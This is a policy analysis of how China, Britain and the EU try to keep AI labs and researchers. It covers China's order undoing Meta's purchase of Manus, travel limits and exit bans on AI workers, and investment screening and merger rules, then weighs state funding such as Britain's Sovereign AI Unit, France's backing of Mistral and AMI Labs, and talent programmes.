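Manus has since raised more than $500 million, its parent company announced on 8 October. Boyu Capital and IDG Capital led the round, and the existing investors Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund joined (AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026), whose headline figure is in Singapore dollars). The round valued the company at $4 billion, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控* (2026). The newspaper's sources said that officials had lifted the limits on both founders, and that Xiao had recently travelled between China and Singapore. Manus keeps its overseas headquarters in Singapore, but all 17 jobs it advertised on 8 October were in Beijing.

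### What the reversal recovered

China recovered ownership of Manus almost completely. A person close to the deal told Lianhe Zaobao that Tencent, HSG and others had bought the shares back from Meta, and that Chinese capital now dominated the company. In August the buyers planned to pay at least as much as Meta had, according to 信報財經新聞's *中國傳計劃解除對Manus創辦人旅行禁令*. If they did, Meta got its money back, and Chinese investors paid to bring back a company that China's government had wanted to keep.

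China may also end up with more of the work than it had before the sale. Manus had already moved its staff to Singapore when Meta bought it in December 2025, so undoing the sale alone would have left the jobs in Singapore.

Knowledge is harder to return than shares. Meta owned Manus for five months before it separated their systems. Manus can delete files, but Meta's engineers will remember any useful design they saw. And if some of the 105 employees preferred to stay with Meta, an order to return the shares couldn't make them go back to Manus.

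Reversing the Manus sale was easier because it happened early, while Manus still had its own product, brand and management. Undoing the DeepMind sale now would be much harder, because a government would have to decide which of Google's people and models to count as DeepMind's.

### How China reached a company in Singapore

China's investment rules cover both direct and indirect foreign investment in the country. Zhou (2026) explains in *The Meta-Manus deal* that the rules define control broadly enough to include material influence over a company's staff or technology. A review has three stages and can take 105 working days, or longer in special cases. During that time the parties can offer changes or withdraw. The final decision can't be appealed.

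Zhou, a lawyer in Beijing, thinks the authorities were worried about losing technology, data and skilled staff to an American rival, and that they saw the move to Singapore as a way around their rules. This is plausible, but the commission hasn't confirmed it. Chambers points out that the AI entry in China's list of controlled technology exports is narrow. It covers things like speech recognition designed specifically for Chinese and minority languages, so Manus's software may not have been on the list.

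Chambers also infers a lot from the order's wording, which it translates as the foreign acquisition of "the Manus project". A project could include engineers, code and data as well as the shares of one company. But Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026) translates the same phrase as "the Manus acquisition project", which would make the project the deal itself. This single phrase is ambiguous, so it is weak evidence for a new legal doctrine.

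The order worked quickly, whatever its legal basis. By comparison, the United States ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business in August 2020, and American investors took majority control only in January 2026. TikTok was a far larger business, and ByteDance could fight the order in court. Manus's founders could not appeal and were in Beijing when the order came. Meta also earns billions of dollars a year from Chinese advertisers, so it had more at stake in China than its purchase of Manus.

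### China's limits on travel

China now requires some AI workers to get permission before traveling abroad. Bloomberg reported in May 2026 that top AI professionals at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek faced limits on foreign travel. In September officials began telling some AI and chip executives that their spouses and children also needed approval, even for short trips (The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026)). The sources were anonymous, and it was unclear how many families this affected. China has long restricted officials and state executives who know secrets, and similar limits at private companies now cover people who build its leading models.

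The second is the exit ban. Rules in force since 15 September 2026 add two grounds that could affect AI workers:

- Citizens who return to China after committing crimes abroad that endanger national security can face a ban of six months to three years, counted from their return (ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026)).
- Citizens who break export-control or technology-trade rules can face a ban if they endanger "industrial or technological security". Press reports don't give a maximum length for this one.

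An engineer in Hangzhou who accepts a job in California doesn't appear to break the technology-trade rules just by doing so. If the engineer also sends the new employer controlled source code, the second ground could apply. Cases in between, such as describing a training method at an interview, are harder to judge. A Taiwanese official argued that the rules make existing practices legal and give border officers more discretion, according to Reuters' *China imposes new travel restrictions on citizens and foreigners* (2026). Taiwan's government has its own reasons to criticise Beijing, but vague terms such as "technological security" support the official's argument. China's internet regulator said that ordinary travellers had nothing to fear.

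China doesn't publish its exit bans, so outsiders can't easily tell how often officials use these powers. People often discover a ban when they try to travel. The campaign group Safeguard Defenders counted about 136,000 court verdicts imposing bans in 2025, ten times as many as five years earlier, according to *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026). That total covers every kind of legal case, so it is weak evidence about AI cases. The best-documented AI case is still that of Manus's founders, which came before the new rules.

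China's retention rate for researchers rose from 37% to 69% between 2019 and 2025, before any of these limits on private AI firms, so the controls can't explain the rise. If officials now bar a few hundred people from leaving, most of those people would probably have stayed anyway. The controls may still matter for the handful who know how a leading lab trains its models.

### Britain's investment screening

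Britain gained a general power to stop sales on security grounds when the National Security and Investment Act came into force in January 2022. Before that, ministers could intervene in a merger only on a few public-interest grounds, and usually only if the target was large enough. DeepMind had no revenue in 2014, so ministers might not have had the power to block its sale.

Under the Act, a buyer must notify the government before taking more than 25% of the shares or votes in a company that works in any of 17 sensitive areas. AI is one of them, but the original regulations cover only its use in advanced robotics, in cyber security, and in identifying or tracking people, objects or events. A start-up training a general chatbot might fall outside all three. The government began consulting on revised definitions in 2025.

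Ministers can also call in deals that nobody had to notify, usually for up to five years after completion. This power covers smaller stakes that give a buyer material influence over a company. It also covers purchases and licences of assets such as source code, so a licence-and-hire deal could come under review because of its licence. The first screening takes up to 30 working days. A full assessment takes another 30, which ministers can extend by 45. They can then clear the deal, attach conditions, block it or order the parties to undo it. A notifiable deal completed without approval has no legal effect.

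The first deal that ministers blocked, in July 2022, was a licensing agreement for technology related to AI, not the sale of a company. The University of Manchester had planned to license a vision sensor, which processes images on the chip itself, to a firm in Beijing. Ministers thought the technology could have military uses.

The UK government has intervened much less against buyers from allied countries. When SoftBank bought Graphcore, the government published no order attaching conditions. Most of the buyers it has stopped had links to China or Russia. In the year to March 2025 it received 1,143 notifications, called in 56 deals for review and made 17 final orders, or about one for every 67 notifications. Nearly all of those orders let the deal go ahead with conditions.

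The UK's National Security and Investment Act is a poor tool for keeping AI labs British, because it allows ministers to act on risks to national security but not to protect jobs, tax revenue or national pride. If Google tried to buy a lab like DeepMind today, ministers could examine the deal, but to block it they would have to argue that American ownership was itself a security risk. The June 2026 export order makes that argument more credible than it was in 2014, but it would still be awkward to make to an ally.

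### When hiring a team counts as a merger

Britain's competition regulator, the CMA, decided that merger law covered Microsoft's 2024 hiring of Inflection's team, even though Microsoft didn't buy the company. British law allows the CMA to review a deal when two "enterprises" stop being separate, and an enterprise can be part of a business's activities. The CMA found that the team, its know-how and the licence to Inflection's technology together made up such a part, because they let Microsoft carry on much of what Inflection had been doing.

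The CMA then cleared the deal in September 2024 because it saw no realistic prospect that competition in Britain would suffer. Inflection's chatbot had only a tiny share of British chatbot use and hadn't been able to grow its audience. The CMA also didn't think that Inflection's models put much pressure on rivals.

The European Commission also considered the deal a merger, but it dropped the case that month after the EU's top court limited which deals national authorities could refer to the Commission. Germany's competition authority agreed that hiring a team could count as a merger, but found that Inflection did too little business in Germany for the authority to act.

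These decisions make it harder to avoid review by hiring a team instead of buying its employer. Microsoft and Inflection were both American, and the CMA could review their deal only because they had users in Britain. Regulators can often review deals between foreign companies in this way. In 2001 the European Commission blocked a merger between two American companies, General Electric and Honeywell, as Chambers recounts. But these decisions don't protect national ownership, because a foreign firm with no competing product could hire away a country's best team without raising any competition problem.

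A merger review can also do little to bring staff back once they have left. The CMA ruled almost six months after Inflection's staff had moved to Microsoft. If it had found a problem, it might have cancelled the licence, but it could hardly have ordered 70 people to resign and return to Inflection.

### The EU's revised screening rules

In the EU, the country where a company is based decides whether to approve or block its purchase by a foreign buyer. Under a 2019 regulation, member states share information about these purchases, and the European Commission can only give an opinion. The regulation didn't require countries to screen investments, and a few didn't.

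In December 2025 the European Parliament and the member states' governments agreed to replace the EU's rules on screening foreign investment. Every member state will have to screen foreign investment in a common list of sensitive areas, which includes certain AI technologies, semiconductors and quantum technology. The new rules also cover purchases by an EU company that a non-EU investor controls, so an American buyer couldn't avoid screening by using its Irish subsidiary. Each member state will still make the final decision on investments in its own country.

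The new duties apply 18 months after the regulation enters into force, so they can't bind anyone before mid-2027. They will change little for Mistral, Europe's leading lab, because France already screens foreign investment in AI and could review a bid for the company today. The revision matters more in countries that have had weak rules or none, where a foreign buyer could have bought a promising start-up without review.

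### Why a democracy can't simply keep its researchers

| Power | What triggers it | Can it undo a completed deal? | Can it stop a researcher from leaving? |
|---|---|---|---|
| China's investment review | Foreign control of a sensitive business with ties to China | Yes | Not by itself |
| China's travel controls | Work that officials consider sensitive, or certain security offences | No, but they put pressure on the parties | Yes |
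| Britain's National Security and Investment Act | Deals that may endanger national security | Yes | No |
| British merger control | Two enterprises combine, which can include hiring a team | Yes, if competition suffers | No |
| The EU's revised screening rules | Foreign investment in listed sensitive areas | Depends on national law | No |

Investment screening applies only to investments, so a government can't use it to stop a researcher from resigning and moving to San Francisco to work at OpenAI. This is also true when a hundred researchers leave separately, even though their departures may harm the country more than the sale of a small lab would.

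Stopping researchers from leaving would restrict a basic right. Under the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty that Britain and all EU countries have ratified, everyone "shall be free to leave any country, including his own". China signed it in 1998 but hasn't ratified it. The right has exceptions, including one for national security, and courts in democracies take passports from some criminal suspects. But a government would have to show that a restriction was lawful and necessary, which would be very difficult if the researcher had broken no law and was only leaving for a better offer.

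Employers also have some power over departures. British courts won't force someone to keep working for a company, but they may enforce a reasonable non-compete clause, which bars a former employee from joining a rival for a time. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had used clauses of up to a year for some British staff. In frontier AI, a year is long enough for much of what a researcher knows to go out of date. But these clauses also stop people from joining or founding local start-ups, so a country that relied on them to reduce emigration could end up with fewer new companies.

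A democracy can also restrict what its citizens do for foreign employers without restricting where they go. In October 2022 the United States barred Americans from supporting the production of certain advanced chips in China without a licence, and some left their jobs there. Britain could in theory write a similar rule for frontier AI. Such a rule would make sense against a hostile state, but most of the researchers Britain loses go to American companies, many of which also employ people in London.

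### What blocking might cost

Governments can point to results from blocking. Most of the costs are still predictions, because China's strictest measures are less than a year old.

**Founders may leave earlier.** Manus moved to Singapore three years after it started in Beijing, and Zhou describes similar moves as common among Chinese start-ups. The order showed that China can still block a sale after a late move, so a founder who hopes to sell to an American firm now has a reason to do the original research abroad too. China's securities regulator is also discouraging companies from listing in Hong Kong through offshore holding companies, according to Withers' *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground*, which makes starting in China and moving offshore later even less attractive. If founders respond by starting in Singapore or California, China will lose companies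 before there is a sale to block. An analyst quoted by the Associated Press expects the order to deter American buyers from similar deals. Both effects could occur, but there are no figures yet for either.

**Investors may pay less.** A start-up is worth less if fewer firms can buy it. Suppose an investor sees a 20% chance of a foreign sale at $2 billion, and otherwise expects $1 billion at home. The company's expected value is $1.2 billion, which falls by 17% to $1 billion if the government rules out foreign buyers. Manus is weak evidence against this. Its $4 billion valuation (about $3.5 billion without the new cash) is about twice what Meta paid, but the price might have risen further with foreign bidders, and investors may have expected a company that had just satisfied Beijing to get favourable treatment. Manus is also only one company, and others may have been affected differently.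 In Britain, where ministers rarely intervene, any discount is probably small for companies with American buyers.

**Students abroad may decide not to return.** A Chinese researcher in America who accepts a job at DeepSeek may now wonder whether attending a conference or visiting a partner abroad will require permission. There is little evidence that this deters anyone. Beijing residents told reporters that the September rules made them anxious, and an immigration agent had received more enquiries about New Zealand's visa for wealthy investors, but neither those residents nor those investors resemble machine-learning graduates. By contrast, Xiao said Manus received more than a thousand résumés within a day of releasing its new version, though he didn't say how many came from abroad.

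To avoid a net loss of researchers, China's travel limits would have to keep at least as many in the country as they deter from returning. At the old rate of departure, about 28 of the Chinese-origin researchers at American institutions in Carnegie's 2025 sample would leave each year. If ten in every 13 went to China, as in the group that Sheehan and Zhuang followed, China would gain about 21 of them. If travel limits deterred half of those, China would lose about ten returnees a year, and the limits would have to keep at least ten comparable people who would otherwise have left. They might easily do so, since the sample also contains about 4,000 researchers in China. But the returnees have included founders such as Yang Zhilin, so a simple count could understate the loss of even one of the ten.

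Surveys of NeurIPS authors won't soon show whether the travel limits keep researchers abroad. Researchers submitted their papers for the 2026 conference in May, the same month that Bloomberg reported the limits at Alibaba and DeepSeek, so the 2027 conference will be the first that could show any effect. Even then, analysts would need to separate people who stayed abroad because of the limits from those who stayed for a better job.

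## Can governments keep labs and researchers by funding them?

A democracy can't order its AI researchers to stay, but it can help fund labs where they would want to work. Britain launched the £500 million Sovereign AI Unit for this purpose on 16 April 2026. The Unit works like a state-owned venture capital fund and tries to get AI companies to start, grow and stay in Britain. France has invested in two Paris labs through its state investment bank, and Britain and the EU also pay scientists to move there.

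### What the Sovereign AI Unit offers

The Unit buys shares in young companies, usually for £1 million to £10 million, on the same terms as private investors. An independent committee makes most of the investment decisions, and ministers don't pick the companies, according to the AI minister's answer in Parallel Parliament's *Sovereign AI Fund* (2026).

The Unit also gives start-ups free computing time, up to a million GPU hours each on public supercomputers, according to the UK government's *AI firms pioneering drug discovery, cheaper supercomputing and more get first backing*. That is about 114 chips running for a year. Mistral used 5.8 million hours on newer chips to train Large 4. If each newer chip does the work of two or three chips in Britain's machines, a start-up's maximum allocation equals 6% to 9% of the computing Mistral used. That is enough to test a new method or train a specialised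 model, but not to train a frontier model.

In return for computing time, the Unit got a right of first refusal on future investment in some of the companies. Normally, a company that has agreed terms with another investor must first let the holder of such a right invest on those terms. If a company were raising £50 million, the Unit could invest £10 million and others would supply the rest. The state would then share in the gains if the company succeeded. As the government describes it, though, the right covers only new investment, so it wouldn't let the state stop Google from buying the whole company.

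Companies that sell shares to the Unit also get visa decisions within a working day, and the Unit pays for their first ten visas for researchers. Recruits use the same visa routes as other skilled workers because there is no special AI visa (Lewis Silkin, *Sovereign AI fund promises fast tracked visas for global AI talent*, 2026). The faster decisions are probably worth more than the visa fees, which are small next to a leading researcher's salary.

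The budget has grown since April, but official figures for the increase differ. In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) and Koopman's *Budget 2026* (2026) put it at £60 million. A month later, the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and National Security Strategic Investment Fund backing British autonomous defence* (2026) put it at £140 million. The Unit's website, Sovereign AI's *Backing British AI Startups*, gives the fund's size as "£600M+", which fits the larger figure better.

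The Unit had bought shares in at least eight companies by the end of November. Global Government Forum's *UK government announces backing of British AI companies under new sovereign fund* (2026) named the first three, and the Unit's jobs page, Sovereign AI's *Portfolio Careers*, lists two more. The other three followed in November.

| Company | What it does | Other money or owners |
|---|---|---|
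| Callosum | Software that lets different AI chips work together | Undisclosed |
| Ineffable Intelligence | AI that learns by trial and error | $1.1bn round led by two American firms |
| Isomorphic Labs | Drug design | Alphabet controls it |
| Olix | AI chips | Not in the Unit's announcement |
| CuspAI | New materials | Not on the Unit's list |
| Potential Sciences | Chemistry models for drug design | Eight-figure round |
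| Fractile | AI chips | Round of more than £500m, with Alphabet's fund CapitalG |
| Agon | Simulated battlefields for testing defence AI | $70m round at a $450m valuation |

Six others got computing time in April: Prima Mente, Cosine, Cursive, Doubleword, Twig Bio and Odyssey. Former senior DeepMind staff founded Cursive.

Few of these companies train general-purpose models. According to Sovereign AI's *From investment to sovereignty* (2026), the Unit aims to make British companies indispensable in a few areas, such as efficient computing and medical research, rather than to outspend larger economies. The British government describes this as "about leverage, not control", according to a page from the US International Trade Administration. If American labs came to depend on Fractile's chips, Britain would have something to bargain with the next time Washington cut off a model. But this leverage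 requires some control, because Britain couldn't bargain with the chips if an American company had already bought Fractile.

### Ineffable Intelligence and its American investors

David Silver, who led reinforcement learning at DeepMind, wants his company, Ineffable Intelligence, to build a system that discovers things from its own experience instead of from human text. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders,’ hiring veterans from Google DeepMind*, used official records to trace the company's early months. Geordie Rose, a Canadian entrepreneur and friend of Silver's, set it up in November 2025. Silver became a director in January 2026, after leaving DeepMind, and a month later Rose no longer had significant control.

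On 27 April Ineffable announced that it had raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5.1 billion, Europe's largest seed round to that point. The American firms Sequoia and Lightspeed led the round, and Nvidia and Google joined it, as Muvija M reported for Reuters. The British Business Bank, the state's development bank, put in $20 million. The Sovereign AI Unit also invested but didn't disclose how much.

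The bank therefore supplied 1.8% of the round. It owns about 0.4% of Ineffable, assuming the valuation includes the new money. If the Unit invested £10 million, the top of its usual range, it and the bank together supplied about 3% of the round and own less than 0.7% of the company.

A stake that size carries almost no power under British company law. Shareholders need 5% of the votes to call a general meeting and more than 25% to block a change to the company's constitution. But an investor can negotiate extra rights by contract, however small its stake. The state could ask for a veto over a sale, or for a relocation clause, which would make the company repay the state's support if it moved abroad. It could also ask for a golden share, a single special share with a permanent veto over certain decisions. The British government has golden shares in Rolls-Royce and BAE Systems, which protect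 limits on foreign ownership.

There is no public sign that it has anything similar in Ineffable. The UK government's *UK backs company building breakthrough AI that can discover new knowledge* described the company as "anchored in Britain" but mentioned no penalty for leaving. In *Who owns the future?*, Darling reported that the government had attached no conditions to the Unit's investments, based on Freedom of Information requests by his campaign group, The New Contract. He concluded that the state could not stop these companies from relocating or selling to a big technology firm. That is slightly overstated, because ministers could still block a sale on national security grounds, though they have no such power over a company that only moves its headquarters. The disclosures concern the Unit, so they don't rule out terms in the British Business Bank's own contract.

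The same disclosures showed that more than a third of the companies the Unit had backed were American-owned. Isomorphic Labs is an odd choice if the aim is British ownership, since Alphabet can decide its future regardless of the Unit's views.

Other national funds often ask companies to keep their research in the country, as the law firm Bristows' *State capital meets supercomputing* points out. The Unit would struggle to impose this condition in a round like Ineffable's, because a company with a billion dollars on offer can turn down £10 million with awkward terms. A repayment clause wouldn't have much effect either, since paying back £10 million on leaving would cost Ineffable only about 0.3% of its April valuation. Start-ups with no other offers would accept stricter terms, but foreign buyers are also the least likely to want them.

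Contracts may be a better way to influence where the work happens. In a Lords debate in June, a critic complained that British start-ups found it too hard to sell to government (Westminster Brief, *Sovereign AI Fund*). By December the government had awarded the first two contracts under a £180 million scheme (Wraight, 2026, *Doubleword and Arondite win first contracts under £180m Sovereign AI scheme*). Both winners will do all the development in Britain and keep the intellectual property. Doubleword gets £2 million over 18 months to run open-weight models on British machines for government use. Arondite, a defence company, will make it easier for the armed forces to swap one supplier's model for another's. Neither contract produces a British frontier model, but both should reduce the harm from losing access to a foreign one.

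Public money probably did little to keep Silver in London. He was already a professor at University College London, and Ineffable had been a British company for five months when the Unit launched. The six people who joined as "cofounders" by September include four of Silver's former DeepMind colleagues and InstaDeep's former head of research. Britain benefits if they would otherwise have gone to California, but most of the credit belongs to DeepMind, which brought many of them together, and to the private investors who can pay them.

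Ownership changed in Britain's favour. The new investors' $1.1 billion bought about 22% of Ineffable, so Silver, his colleagues and the earliest backers presumably hold most of the rest, whereas Alphabet owns all of DeepMind. Ineffable still depends on Google, which is a shareholder and in July became a supplier of its computing power.

The Unit's chair, James Wise, argues that small investments can change a company's course and that the Unit can introduce founders to larger investors (quoted in Tech.eu's *Sovereign AI moving at speed “Craig David would blush at”* (2026)). His argument is more believable for a company like Potential Sciences, where a few million pounds could be a large part of the funding round, than for Ineffable or Fractile.

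### Mistral and AMI Labs in Paris

A bigger stake can come with a seat on a company's strategic committee. ASML, the Dutch maker of chipmaking machines, received one at Mistral when it invested €1.3 billion in September 2025 at a valuation of €11.7 billion. Its stake was about 11%, though later investment may have diluted it. To buy 11% of Ineffable in April, the British state would have needed about $570 million, more than four-fifths of the Unit's original budget.

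Mistral, like Ineffable, started with American private money and a little public money. The American firm Lightspeed led Mistral's first round in 2023, and the French state's bank, Bpifrance, has invested since that round. The French government has also been a customer, and its armed forces have an agreement to use Mistral's models. Darling cites a Harvard Business School study that linked France's preference for open-source software in public purchasing to a 9% to 18% annual rise in technology start-ups. That finding covers software companies in general, so it can't show that state contracts made Mistral succeed.

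Mistral is the only one of the three labs with a result on the usual rankings, where its Large 4 model put France third in October. It has also stayed based in France for more than three years. France can reasonably call that a success, but Bpifrance isn't responsible for most of it.

Yann LeCun's AMI Labs raised about $1 billion in March 2026, at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money. Cathay Innovation of Paris and the American firm Greycroft co-led the round with three other investors, and Bpifrance also took part. The company develops world models, which predict how a situation will change rather than which word comes next, so language model rankings are a poor test of it.

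AMI has its headquarters in Paris, but LeCun is also a professor at New York University. France has therefore gained a company, its tax payments and the researchers it hires in Paris, though LeCun himself may not have moved back. A survey that classified him by his university would still count him as working in America.

### Paying researchers to move

Britain's Global Talent Taskforce looks for researchers, founders and investors abroad and helps them with visas and relocation, according to Lewis Silkin's *New sovereign venture fund offers immigration benefits for international AI talent* (2026). Mishcon de Reya's *Sovereign AI Fund* adds that the support covers relocation and research costs over five years. The money comes from the £54 million Global Talent Fund, which the government expected to bring 60 to 80 people to Britain across all fields.

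That works out at £675,000 to £900,000 per recruit, or £135,000 to £180,000 a year. Leading American AI companies pay an average salary of about £205,000 for technical jobs, before shares and bonuses, so a British university would have less to spend a year on a recruit's whole project than these companies pay in salary alone. Meta's largest reported offer to a single researcher was more than four times the entire fund.

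The EU's Choose Europe programme, launched in May 2025, has €500 million for 2025 to 2027. At the British cost per person, that would pay for roughly 460 to 620 scientists across all subjects. Individual universities also have their own schemes. Aix-Marseille in France set aside €15 million for about 20 researchers from America and received nearly 300 applications. Its first eight recruits, introduced in June 2025, included a historian and a climate scientist.

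Choose Europe and the Global Talent Fund are open to all the sciences, and there is no clear public total of the AI researchers either has recruited. The number is probably small, because these schemes suit scientists who rely on public grants, and most people at frontier labs don't. They could still help recruit AI professors, for whom the pay gap is narrower. Ten professors who each accepted two new doctoral students a year would take on 100 in five years, more people than the whole Global Talent Fund aims to bring in, though those students could later leave the country.

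### Public budgets and what Alphabet spends

Alphabet's planned $205 billion of AI spending in 2026 is about $23 million an hour. The table compares this with public budgets, converted at early December's exchange rates.

| Public sum | In dollars | Time Alphabet takes to spend as much |
|---|---|---|
| British Business Bank's stake in Ineffable | $20m | 51 minutes |
| Global Talent Fund, £54m | $70m | 3 hours |
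| Choose Europe, €500m | $540m | 23 hours |
| Sovereign AI Unit, £640m at most | $830m | 36 hours |
| Seven planned EU "gigafactories", €30bn | $33bn | 58 days |
| The EU's stated need, €500bn | $540bn | 2.6 years |

Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness* (2026) reports that Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, gave the last two figures in Dublin on 13 November. She thinks Europe needs at least €500 billion for technological sovereignty as a whole, and only part of that would go to AI. The planned gigafactories, which are large computing centres, would cover just 6% of the €500 billion.

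European governments have promised more money than these schemes suggest. The news site Sifted, cited by Bristows, counted nearly €80 billion in public funds for start-ups and their investors since early 2025. But €70 billion of that is what the European Investment Bank plans to lend and invest across all of technology by 2027.

Alphabet's spending is daunting, but the comparison is partly unfair because much of the money pays for data centres that serve customers, which a new lab doesn't need. If DeepMind had stayed independent, it would have needed about £1.4 billion in outside money between the date of its sale and the end of 2019. The Unit's whole budget could have covered nearly half of that. A government could therefore afford a meaningful stake in a frontier lab if it started early and put most of such a budget into one company. It would also have a good chance of losing the money,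 which is the reason to spread it across companies, as the Unit does.

American companies fund British research on a similar scale to the state. Nvidia has promised researchers at three British universities $50 million of computing power a year for five years (Koopman (2026), in *Nvidia’s $250m UK AI bet sparks warning over 'foreign dependence'*). The Unit planned to give start-ups computing time worth "tens of millions of pounds" in its first year. Nvidia also plans to buy minority stakes in five British start-ups, including Prima Mente, which received computing time from the Unit in April.

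### What would count as success?

The AI minister told Parliament that the government would judge the fund by whether it helps important AI companies grow and keeps them in Britain, attracts private money and strengthens the wider industry. These aims can conflict. If Google bought Callosum for ten times what the Unit paid per share, taxpayers would make a large profit, but Britain would lose control of the company.

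Private money is also a misleading measure. Sovereign AI's *Investment beyond the cash* points to an earlier programme in which £100 million of public grants led to more than £1.25 billion of private investment, a ratio of 12.5 to 1. By the same method, the British Business Bank's $20 million in Ineffable would be credited with attracting $1.08 billion, a ratio of 54 to 1. That ratio is high because the bank contributed so little, and it would have been higher if the bank had put in only $1 million.

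Better measures would follow the parts of a national position that the government wants to protect.

| Measure | Success by 2031 | Known by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | Most of the companies' researchers still work in Britain | Ineffable has hired six senior people |
| Ownership | Foreign firms haven't bought the best companies | More than a third of those backed were already American-owned when Darling's group asked |
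| Model rank | A British-owned model near the frontier | None; Mistral leads outside America and China |
| Access | Public services can switch to models on British machines | The first two contracts |

Staff counts can mislead because a company can grow abroad without leaving Britain. Arondite has tripled its workforce to 80 this year and plans an office in Oslo, and Agon already has one in Berlin. Analysts should therefore look at where a company's senior researchers work as well as where it is headquartered.

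Even in 2031, the results may be hard to interpret. Of 147 European start-ups founded between 2008 and 2021 that reached a value of $1 billion, 40 moved their headquarters abroad, according to Mario Draghi's *The future of European competitiveness* (2024), a report for the European Commission. At the same rate, 27%, the eight companies in which the Unit is known to hold shares would have about an 8% chance of all staying without any help. The chance of no more than one leaving would be about 31%, so if one left, that would be too high to credit the Unit with keeping the other seven. The Unit also chose companies that already wanted to be in Britain, so they were probably less likely to leave anyway. A fairer test would compare them with companies that applied and narrowly missed out.
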